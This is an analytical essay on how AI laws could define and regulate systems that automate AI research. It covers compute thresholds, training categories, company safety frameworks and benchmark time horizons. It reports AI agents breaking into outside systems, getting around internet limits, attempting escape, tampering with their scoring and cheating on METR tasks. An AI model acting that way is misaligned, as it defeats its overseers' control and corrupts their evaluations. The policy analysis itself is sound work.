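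A company's research spending can rise while the compute used to train its main model falls. OpenAI's final training run for its main model apparently shrank between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Over roughly the same period, its spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates from press reports. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. The EU's rules don't count most such experiments toward a model's training compute.

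Inference can also feed back into training. Ord describes a cycle in which a developer gives a model extra inference to improve its answers, trains a new model to produce those better answers directly, and repeats the process with the new model. AlphaGo Zero learned this way, starting from a network with random parameters. Within 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had trained for months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

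Ord thinks a similar cycle for language models could amount to recursive self-improvement, though he says it might stall early, take too long at each step or work only in fields like mathematics and coding. The EU's cumulative count would include most of this inference because the outputs become private training data. But a company could repeat the cycle many times before outsiders learned how capable its models had become, so Ord favours making companies disclose their models' current capabilities and their immediate plans to increase them.

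### Compute as a first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that many techniques improve a model without adding to its counted training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Pistillo and Villalobos also cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who objects that a threshold encourages companies to get their models under it, which may not make the models less dangerous.

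Defenders of thresholds accept most of these facts but still think a threshold can be useful. Heim and Koessler call compute thresholds one tool among many, and consider it misguided to debate whether capability tests are better, since regulators can use both. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published shortly after the veto of SB 1047, proposes that developers be required to test models above a compute threshold for dangerous abilities, with any restrictions depending on the results.

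The article argues that without a filter, developers would have to run expensive tests on every new model. Many start-ups couldn't afford them, and most of the models tested would obviously pose no danger. Other filters, such as the number of users, often work only after release. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that until governments can evaluate AI systems well, compute and cost may be the only workable proxies.

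This is a good answer for large general-purpose models, whose research ability is hard to predict before testing. Hooker's criticism is much stronger against a rule that restricts models based on compute alone.

Later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter picked out, but they can't catch a dangerous model that it missed, because nobody will test it. Small, specialised research systems are likely to be among those missed. Brundage and colleagues use pre-training compute as their example of a proxy that can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and inference have become more important. They also warn that a specialised system may be dangerous in its own field and still do badly on general benchmarks. Replacing compute with a test of general ability would therefore miss some of the same systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks.

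The two-stage proposal also depends on dangerous abilities appearing first in the largest models. The Transformer article deliberately does not address how to handle these abilities once they spread to smaller models. They may spread soon, since Epoch AI's review of 2025 suggests any ability seen at the frontier is likely to be widely available within a year. Research ability might even appear first in a mid-sized model if its developer concentrates post-training on research tasks.

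Transformer acknowledges that reasoning models weaken compute thresholds as a filter. It suggests also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or covering any model that performs as well as those above the threshold, which it admits is "a bit of a fudge". The European Commission's power to designate individual models could also help, but the Commission would first have to find them, and an internal research agent has no customers and may never appear on a public benchmark.

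The concern about start-ups is also weaker for automated research. In the example of a million copies, a start-up could perhaps raise $8 million to train the model, but very few could spend $216 million to run it for three months. A filter based on the compute a company gives its research agents would therefore exempt small developers, much as a training threshold does, and would cover large research operations that use small models.

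## Sorting training by kind and purpose

Legislators can also sort training into training-scope categories, which are legal classes defined by the training's breadth, data, stage or purpose rather than its size alone. Most laws with a compute threshold already contain such a category, because they apply the threshold only to general models. In principle, a category could cover only the training that produces AI systems that do AI research.

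Training a model to write software is hard to classify. It produces a coding assistant, which is one of the most ordinary AI products on sale. It also teaches the model most of the skills of a research engineer, whose job is largely to write code, run it and fix it when it fails. A category that includes this training covers much of the AI industry, but excluding it leaves out the main ingredient of automated research.

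### Breadth

California's SB 53 applies its threshold of 10^26 operations only to foundation models, which it defines as models trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives repeats all three conditions. The bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold, but not lower it or change the three conditions.

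A model that fails any one of the conditions is outside the law, however much compute it took to train. This rightly excludes a weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations on satellite and sensor readings, because it can only forecast. But it could also exclude a model that a company trains from scratch on only code, machine-learning papers and records of old experiments. The company could argue that its data set isn't broad and that it designed the model for one job. Neither text defines how to measure breadth, so a court would have to decide. If it agreed with the company, the law wouldn't cover a model built to do AI research, whatever its size.

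Developers usually start from a general model, though, and add research skills in post-training. Such a model was still trained on broad data and can do many other things, so it probably meets the three conditions. The breadth test therefore misses few research agents at present. But it treats a research agent and a customer-service chatbot the same if they took the same amount of compute to train.

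The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because this is hard to judge, the European Commission's guidelines add a rule of thumb. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language (as text or speech) or produce images or video from text. The Commission chose this figure because it is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. By the parameter method, that amount of data is about 17 trillion tokens.

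Either part of the rule can misclassify a model, so the guidelines allow exceptions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech produces text and may use more than 10^23 FLOP in training, but it isn't general-purpose because it does one narrow job.

The EU test handles the purpose-built AI researcher better than California's does. Code is a kind of text, so the model would meet the EU's rule of thumb at 10^23 FLOP. To avoid being covered, the company would have to argue that a system able to write almost any program can do only a narrow range of tasks. But 10^23 FLOP costs only about $140,000 at the rental price assumed earlier, and the class includes many harmless models, so the Act attaches only light duties to models in this class.

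### Data

Executive Order 14110 sorted models by their data when it set its lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. Data is a fairly good basis for a category in biology. DNA and protein sequences look unlike any other text, so an auditor can measure their share of a data set. The developer also knows that share before training begins, and most commercial products don't need such data.

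The weak point is the word "primarily". If it means more than half, a developer with 2 trillion tokens of biological sequences could raise its model's threshold from 10^23 to 10^26 by adding 2.1 trillion tokens of ordinary text, without removing any of the biological data. A drafter could prevent this by applying the lower threshold to any model trained on more than a fixed amount of sequence data.

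That fix doesn't work for code. A small coding model might be trained on a trillion tokens of code, and a large general model on 15 trillion tokens, of which 3 trillion are code. A rule about models trained mainly on code would miss the large model, even though it was trained on three times as much code as the small one. A rule about the absolute amount of code would cover the large model, but also nearly every other large language model, because they too are trained on huge amounts of code.

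A lower threshold for models trained on records of AI experiments, with the code, the results and the researchers' reasoning, might identify systems that can automate AI research more accurately than any rule about code in general. Such records are much rarer than ordinary code, and training a coding assistant hardly requires them. The most valuable ones are probably inside a few companies. The threshold would still miss a developer that used reinforcement learning to let its model practise research, since the model would then produce its own records.

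### Stage

A separate limit on post-training would address that case more directly. California's law and the FRONTIER Act add together the compute from all stages of training. Under a single threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer could pre-train a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and spend another 7 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning without crossing it. A separate post-training threshold of 10^25 would cover this model but not one with the same total compute that had received only light fine-tuning.

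Developers use post-training to turn a general model into an agent, so the stage has some connection with research ability. But they also use it to make coding assistants and mathematics tutors. A limit on post-training counts all of these uses together unless the drafter adds a second test.

Developers could also move work from one stage to the other. If the law limited post-training more strictly than pre-training, they could mix thousands of worked examples of debugging and experiment design into the pre-training data. The model would still learn from reading these examples, though less than from practising, and the compute would count towards the more generous pre-training limit.

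### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that sorts training by size, stage, method and purpose. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that artificial superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that there is no political will for this today, and describe their figures as guesses. The draft is still useful to anyone writing a much milder law, because its definitions are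 unusually complete.

The costs in this table are for 16-bit training at the rental price assumed earlier.

| Training | Rule in the draft treaty | Cost of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to $14,000 |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, approved techniques only | $14,000 to $1.4 million |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless an exemption applies | Over $1.4 million |
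| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | Over $140,000 |

The ban's compute threshold is a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a hundredth of the usual American one. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and would have been illegal under the ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold. They would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict that before training. They therefore set the compute limit low enough to leave a margin for better methods.

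In the middle band, a country must report each run in advance to the treaty's technical body and hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be on site and approve the run in writing. The technical body can demand copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

Runs in this band may use only techniques on an approved list, which may be the draft's most interesting provision for automated research. Recursive self-improvement requires AI systems to find better training methods and developers to use those methods on the next model. An agent could still discover a better method, but nobody could use it in a run above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body had approved it. The rule interrupts the loop without anyone having to decide whether a particular model counts as an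 AI researcher. It would also delay harmless improvements, and the body would need enough expertise to judge each new technique.

The definition of a training run is also broad enough to include large searches in which developers train a model many times with different settings. If agents tested a thousand variants at 2 × 10^21 FLOP each, each would fall in the free band, but the whole search would use 2 × 10^24 FLOP and break the ban. The European Commission's rules, in contrast, mostly exempt exploratory runs.

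The draft sets a separate post-training limit because many models above 10^24 FLOP are already public and no treaty can recall them, but governments can still try to prevent large modifications. It treats any further training of a model from before the treaty as post-training, so a company can't resume pre-training on an old model and claim the higher limit. As written, the limit also applies to new models, although the commentary describes it as a rule for old ones.

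DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If a fifth of that was post-training, as Erben and colleagues estimated for the European Commission, its post-training used about eight times the treaty's limit. The limit would then have stopped one of the best-known reasoning models. But the fine-tuning method that Pistillo and Villalobos cite can use as little as 0.1% of the pre-training compute. For a model the size of R1, that is about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, well inside the free band. A small team could legally give an old open model some extra training on research tasks without telling anyone. The team could perhaps repeat this many times, because neither the definitions nor the article on training contains a clear rule for adding up successive small runs on the same model.

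### Limits on research itself

Scher and colleagues think training limits alone would fail. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP will take 10^24 a little over four years later. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2.

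The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose systems significantly more capable, or dramatically cheaper to develop
- methods of training across scattered computers, or of evading the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would classify each restricted activity as either controlled or prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled activities and stop prohibited research. The draft also forbids supporting prohibited research by funding, teaching or publishing it.

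This is a category of research, not of training, and it applies whoever does the work. It would cover a company that ran ten thousand copies of a mid-sized model to look for a better training method, even if none of its training runs came near a threshold, and a professor doing the same work with a whiteboard. This would severely restrict science, and Scher and colleagues concede that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. Their main American precedent, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, made certain nuclear information secret by default. They acknowledge that it is unsettled whether the US Constitution allows this for information that private citizens create themselves.

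The draft offers much less on the use of existing models. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes methods that don't change the model's parameters, such as prompting, so it seems to exclude most scaffolds too. This focus was deliberate. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that running existing models didn't obviously do much to advance superintelligence, but warned that governments would also need controls on inference once AI could substantially automate its own development. The success rates that OpenAI now reports for its research agents make the 2025 judgement look dated.

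### Exemptions for narrow uses

The technical body could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considered safe, unless the United States or China objected. Exempt projects could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, and those in the middle band could expect approval by default. Research on applications such as drug discovery and materials science would stay unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general cognitive abilities.

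Some exemptions are easy to grant. A model that estimates the probability of a tumour from a chest scan can't write a training program, whatever its developer intends. Exemptions are harder to decide when a company further trains a general language model to assist with medical research. The assistant reads studies, writes code to analyse patient records and trains small models to predict which patients will recover. Training those models is machine-learning engineering as well as medical research.

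The exemption for research on particular applications has a similar problem, because the significance of a method often becomes clear only after other people have used it for something else. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, presented it mainly as a better system for translation. A regulator at the time would probably have classed the work as narrow and useful, and exempted it.

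Training models to do safety research is even harder to exempt. Such a model has to form hypotheses about other models, run experiments on them and often retrain them, so training it means training an AI researcher. A law could exempt this training for its benefits, but the resulting model would be just as able to work on making AI more capable.

A drafter can avoid much of this by exempting models according to their inputs and outputs instead of their field. The chest-scan model qualifies because it can only output a probability, and a weather model qualifies because it can only output a forecast, but a medical assistant that writes and runs code does not qualify. Inspectors can check a model's inputs and outputs without asking what it is for. Some valuable medical systems would not be exempt, but they could still operate under the ordinary rules.

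### How OpenAI and Anthropic sorted their own training

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had to sort their own training quickly and decide which work was risky enough to stop. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic had found that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests.

OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes pauses for two categories of training. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment", a category defined by training stage and purpose. It also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, a category defined by size, on hold for longer.

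According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a report on the company's forthcoming model, the large run restarted on 28 August while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. A rule based on size would have let the smaller runs resume first. OpenAI evidently found size a poor guide to which work was ready to resume.

The phrase "intended for deployment" would also be bad to copy into a statute. Read literally, it leaves out models that a company plans to keep for its own research, which are the models a law on automated research most needs to cover. OpenAI had other controls that didn't depend on its plans for a model. It required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools, if the model was at least as capable as its earlier model Sol.

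In September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's limits on internet access. The company responded by pausing a much wider category of work, which IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported as training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. OpenAI's own wording was "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)".

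That sentence has two readings. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, OpenAI paused all training of these models. If it applies to the whole list, ordinary pre-training could continue, because a model doesn't use tools while learning to predict text. Much of the press reported a pause in training without qualification. But when the work restarted on 1 October, NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* described it as reinforcement learning and internal inference, which fits the second reading better. The same ambiguity in a statute could make it unclear whether a pre-training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars was legal.

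Tool use is nevertheless one of the more promising categories. An AI that does research needs tools to run experiments, and an inspector can tell from the training software whether a model had them. The category separates training an agent from training a chatbot that only writes replies, without anyone having to prove what the training is for, but it doesn't separate research agents from coding assistants, which also need tools. Regulators could also set conditions on tool use instead of banning it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI restarted its training with internet access barred.

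Anthropic sorted its training more finely, by environment. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in environments, each made up of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and a program that scores the result. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company paused training unreleased models in "higher-risk" environments for several weeks. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still on hold pending human review and others pending better detection software.

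A regulator could also sort training by environment, placing special duties on environments in which the model trains other models or improves training code, and leaving alone those in which it repairs websites. This would separate research from other software work better than any category so far, but somebody would have to sort a very large number of tasks. In the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It froze all changes for about a month, and in that time flagged over 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or scoring that the model could cheat. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the warnings from its automated checks. A government would probably find sorting harder, because it would be asking a vaguer question about tasks that the company might prefer to keep, whereas Anthropic wanted to find the defects.

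### Why skill carries over

Even a perfect sorting of environments might not achieve much. Say a company uses a thousand environments, 50 of which involve machine learning, and a law makes it drop those 50. In the other 950, the model still practises reading unfamiliar code, finding out why programs are slow, and testing guesses about faults. An engineer who learned these skills on databases can apply some of them to a program that trains a neural network. Pre-training also exposes the model to text about machine learning, so it may need only a little practice, or a good scaffold, to combine that knowledge with its programming skills.

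Anthropic's report contains related evidence about behaviour rather than skill. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In later simulations with different tasks, the model tried to break out of its simulated enclosure and attack other systems, and it tampered with its own scoring. In an earlier case, a model that had trained on some tasks mentioning a reviewer began to leave notes for "the reviewer" in tasks that had none. Habits from one set of tasks spread to others, even when the developer didn't want them to. This is a reason to doubt that training on one kind of task affects only that kind, though it doesn't show how far a skill such as debugging spreads.

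Training on software probably helps a great deal with research engineering, which is similar work, and less with choosing a research direction or explaining a strange result. A category that excluded ordinary software training could therefore still cover the training that turns a good engineer into an independent scientist, if anyone could identify that training. The category would work only if research scientists' abilities are hard to acquire as a by-product of other training, which no one has established.

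### Why purpose is hard to prove

Courts routinely judge purpose, and product law often depends on it. American regulators decide whether something is a medical device largely by its intended use, and their usual evidence is the maker's labels and advertisements. This works because, to sell a product, a company has to tell customers what it is for. A company that trains a research agent for itself never has to advertise it, so regulators would have to rely on internal documents that its own staff write.

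Even if a company writes these documents honestly, they may not settle the question, because one training run usually serves several purposes. A company may train a model to write software both for paying customers and for its own researchers. It will emphasise the customers if the law restricts training "for AI research", and call the run an experiment if the law restricts training for products. OpenAI and Anthropic had no reason to describe their training selectively, because they invented their categories for their own use. Their experience therefore makes sorting by purpose look easier than it would be in law.

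The purpose can also change after training. A company might train a coding assistant, accurately report that purpose, then discover six months later that the model is excellent at designing experiments and start using it for research. A drafter could require the company to report the change, but that rule would govern how the company uses the model, and the category of training would add nothing to it.

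Scher and colleagues avoid having to prove what a developer wanted. Their draft presumes that any AI development that breaks the limits without explicit authorisation is aimed at superintelligence. An ordinary statute could use a milder presumption, that reinforcement learning with tools above some amount of compute is training for AI research, and let the developer rebut it. The developer of a customer-service agent would then submit evidence that its model is bad at research. A coding company would find that much harder, since its model might well be good at research. In either case the regulator would be judging what the model can do rather than why the developer trained it.

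## Defining the system by its ability to do AI research

Legislators can also use a capability criterion, which defines the regulated system by whether it can do AI research, whatever the developer's purposes. This would cover a mid-sized model that good post-training had turned into an excellent researcher, which a compute threshold misses, and leave out a huge model that is no good at AI research. But the drafter has to decide how much research ability should bring a system under the law, and somebody has to measure that ability.

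### Company thresholds

AI companies wrote the first capability criteria for their voluntary safety policies, which list the abilities that will lead the companies to add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research.

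OpenAI would accept either of two signs that a model is Critical. One is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the second sign a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, the company would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it could confirm that the model was Critical this way.

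OpenAI promises only stronger security controls at the High level, but at the Critical level it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of this version, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what those safeguards would be. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the existing thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

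Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines its threshold by a rate of progress. Version 3.0, from February 2026, described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers told Anthropic that this could mean doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. The second is probably much easier to reach, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold as a doubling of the pace of capability improvement.

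On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met this threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expects to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had published a safety report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, concluding that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. Legislators who copied the threshold into a statute would have to specify which of these it applies to, or Anthropic could be both above and below the legal line in the same week.

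Anthropic has also loosened what it promises to do about a dangerous model. The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* that, under version 3.0, the company would no longer stop developing such a model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy a plan rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Such a pause doesn't by itself stop a company from using the models in its own research.

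The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one threshold for acceleration and another for automation. A model reaches the automation threshold if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable total cost. The cost condition is useful because it limits how much computation the model may use to match the team. For example, an agent that needed $50 million of computing to replace five people would not reach the threshold.

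The OpenAI and Google thresholds would be awkward to put in a statute because they are defined relative to the company's own staff. A regulator can't easily decide what "any team of researchers at Google" means for a start-up with twelve employees.

### The EU Code and the Sanders-Casar bill

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary text that providers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. It lists the ability to "automate AI research and development" among the capabilities providers should consider when they look for systemic risks. It also mentions models that autonomously create or improve other models as a possible cause of humans losing control.

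Under the Code, providers define their own measurable tiers of capability and decide what safeguards each tier needs. The Code doesn't set a level at which this ability becomes too great, so the EU has left the hardest part of the definition to companies, which could set very different limits. These parts of the Code also apply only to models with systemic risk, so they don't cover a smaller model unless the Commission designates it.

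In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. They had not yet released the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two alternative definitions of superintelligence.

The first definition covers a system whose mental abilities equal or surpass those of a human "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It doesn't specify whether the human is an average adult or a leading specialist, or how many tasks make a broad range. Models already on sale outperform most people at programming, translation and mathematics, so a prosecutor could argue that they are illegal superintelligence. The sponsors probably meant something much stronger. American courts can strike down a criminal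 law that ordinary people can't understand, and this definition would invite a challenge on those grounds.

It also covers systems that someone can "easily" modify to reach that level. This is sensible because post-training and scaffolds are cheap, and a company could otherwise avoid the ban by leaving out the last step. But the drafters would have to say how much work counts as easy.

The second definition covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. It resembles the definition in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Nobody can test this ability directly, so a court would have to rely on simulations and expert opinion.

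Neither definition mentions AI research. An agent that could design a far better successor but do little else might be legal under both, although the successor would be illegal.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act, word by word

The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to a legal definition of the ability to do AI research. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June 2026, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

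The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would have the Secretary of Commerce set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models and developers above them. Those developers would have seven days to report certain events, including evidence that a designated model, "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" work on advanced AI systems. The clause lists five kinds of such work: research, development, evaluation, engineering and improvement. A violation could cost $2 million for each day it continued. As Fist, Khan and colleagues point out in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the duty would extend to models that a company uses only internally.

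The bill gives no figure for "materially". Suppose coding takes up 40% of a company's research work and AI makes it three times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the whole process then runs about 1.36 times as fast (1 / (0.6 + 0.4/3)). The developer could call that an ordinary productivity gain, and the Commerce Department could call it material. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling and OpenAI's lagging indicator is a fivefold speed-up, so a company could cite its competitors' policies to argue that 36% isn't enough. American securities law calls a fact "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, but that test doesn't produce a number either.

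Whether a speedup is material also depends on the baseline. Suppose each new model makes research 1.3 times as fast as the one before, and a regulator decides that only a doubling is material. No model ever qualifies if each is compared with its predecessor, but the third qualifies if the baseline is research before the first of these models, because 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 is about 2.2. OpenAI and Anthropic both tie their thresholds to past years, which captures these cumulative gains and may be why they do it. The bill doesn't specify a baseline.

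The definition is unclear about whether "materially" applies only to "accelerate" or also to "automate". If it applies only to "accelerate", any automation counts, including an agent that runs routine evaluations overnight. If it applies to both, someone has to decide how much of the work an agent must take over. The five kinds of work listed in the clause make it broader still, because software tools have automated parts of AI engineering for years.

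The "ability" belongs to a model, but the model needs a scaffold and inference to do research. Help Net Security reports that by mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher using coding agents used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the 90th percentile used over $7,000. A test that allowed the model $10 per task could therefore miss abilities that the company's staff rely on every day. The bill doesn't specify which scaffold or inference budget to assume.

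The bill covers a company that substantially modifies someone else's model, including by fine-tuning, if the Secretary determines that the change takes the model over a threshold. This suits research agents better than the EU's rule, which covers a company only if its modification uses a third of the original training compute. It is less clear whether adding a new scaffold would count as modifying the model.

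The word "unprompted" could defeat most of the clause's purpose. Almost every model acts on a prompt, if only an instruction to start work, so on the strictest reading the clause would cover almost nothing. A court might instead read the word to mean that nobody had prompted the model to do AI research. The clause would then cover an agent that was supposed to fix a billing program and started retraining itself, but not a company that told ten thousand agents to find a better training method, because those agents would be following instructions.

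Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office suggests a broader meaning in its press release, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, which describes models that can "autonomously accelerate the development of more powerful AI systems". An agent can work autonomously after one instruction, so this would cover the ten thousand agents. But a judge would give much more weight to the text of the law than to a press release. If the drafters care about autonomy, "without step-by-step human direction" would be a better phrase.

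The drafters may also have chosen "unprompted" to exclude behaviour that appears only in tests. Another clause in the same list, on models that evade human oversight, explicitly excludes such behaviour. If "unprompted" has the same effect, no benchmark result would count as evidence, because every benchmark starts with a prompt. The Secretary could partly fix this problem by rule, since the bill lets the department add other reportable capabilities.

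The word "demonstrated" leaves a different gap, because this clause doesn't require a developer to test for research ability. The developer has to report the ability only if it knows or reasonably believes that a system has demonstrated it and that it could have serious implications for national security or public safety. A company that tested little and considered its own research safe might have nothing to report.

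### Tests of research engineering

A research-engineering benchmark gives an agent some code, a computer and a goal that a program can score. METR's *RE-Bench* (2024) has seven such tasks, including making a program for AI chips run faster and finding the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between a model's size and its training data. METR compared agents with 61 human experts. When both had two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high.

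Those agents are long out of date, but the experiment shows why a legal test has to specify the time allowed. The same agents did far better than the experts under one time limit and far worse under another.

*PaperBench* (2025), from OpenAI, tests whether agents can reproduce 20 published machine-learning papers. It divides the work into more than 8,000 graded items, so an agent can earn partial credit for writing the right code even if it fails to reproduce the final result. The test covers only research that people have already designed and judged worth doing.

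*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) used a test closer to real research. It gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

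Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and researchers may be strict judges of a machine's attempt at their own question. Still, whether a law covers these agents depends on its wording. A law about automating AI "engineering" could cover them, since the agents did all of the engineering, but one about automating AI research from start to finish would not, because the people best placed to judge their work didn't accept it.

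This fits what OpenAI reports about its own staff. According to Help Net Security, they gave agents longer and more complex tasks during 2026, but the agents rarely did high-level planning. Benchmarks measure little of this planning because a program can't score it.

### Time horizons and a 40-hour line

A time horizon summarizes a model's performance on many tasks in a single number. METR finds out how long each task takes a skilled person, then has the model attempt all of them. It fits a curve to the results that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

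Suppose that each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success. For a model with a 50% horizon of *h* hours, the chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then:

chance of success = h / (h + t)

If a model with a time horizon of 40 hours completes half of all 40-hour tasks and 80% of 10-hour tasks, then a threshold of 40 hours at a 50% success rate is the same as one of 10 hours at 80%. A statute therefore has to specify a success rate as well as a task length.

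A threshold of 40 hours, a working week, looks reasonable because an agent that can be left alone for a week of research work is doing more than assisting. However, METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons that long. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

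Cheating is a further problem, as METR's June 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol show. The model often got a passing score without doing the task as intended, and METR obtained three very different time horizons depending on how it scored the cheating. The last column of the table uses the simplified formula above.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | Status under a 40-hour line | Chance of completing a 40-hour task |
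|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | Not covered | 22% |
| Intermediate treatment | 71 hours | Covered | 64% |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Covered | Over 87% |

If the model's time horizon is 11.3 hours, it would be well below the legal threshold of 40 hours, and its developer would have no obligations under the law. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that horizons double about every four months. At that rate, models would take another seven months to reach the threshold. If the model's horizon is 71 hours, models would have crossed the threshold about three months before this one. If it is over 270 hours, they would have crossed it at least eleven months before this one, and the regulator would have missed several generations of models.

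A model that cheats on a task hasn't shown that it can do it, which is a reason to score the attempt as a failure. But the model might have succeeded honestly if cheating had been impossible, so scoring every such attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting cheating as success overstates research skill, although a regulator worried about loss of control might find skill at getting around tests more alarming than research skill. METR doesn't regard the figures as robust. A statute that referred only to "a 50% time horizon of 40 hours" would let the tester decide whether the law applied by choosing how to score cheating.

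### When a test runs out

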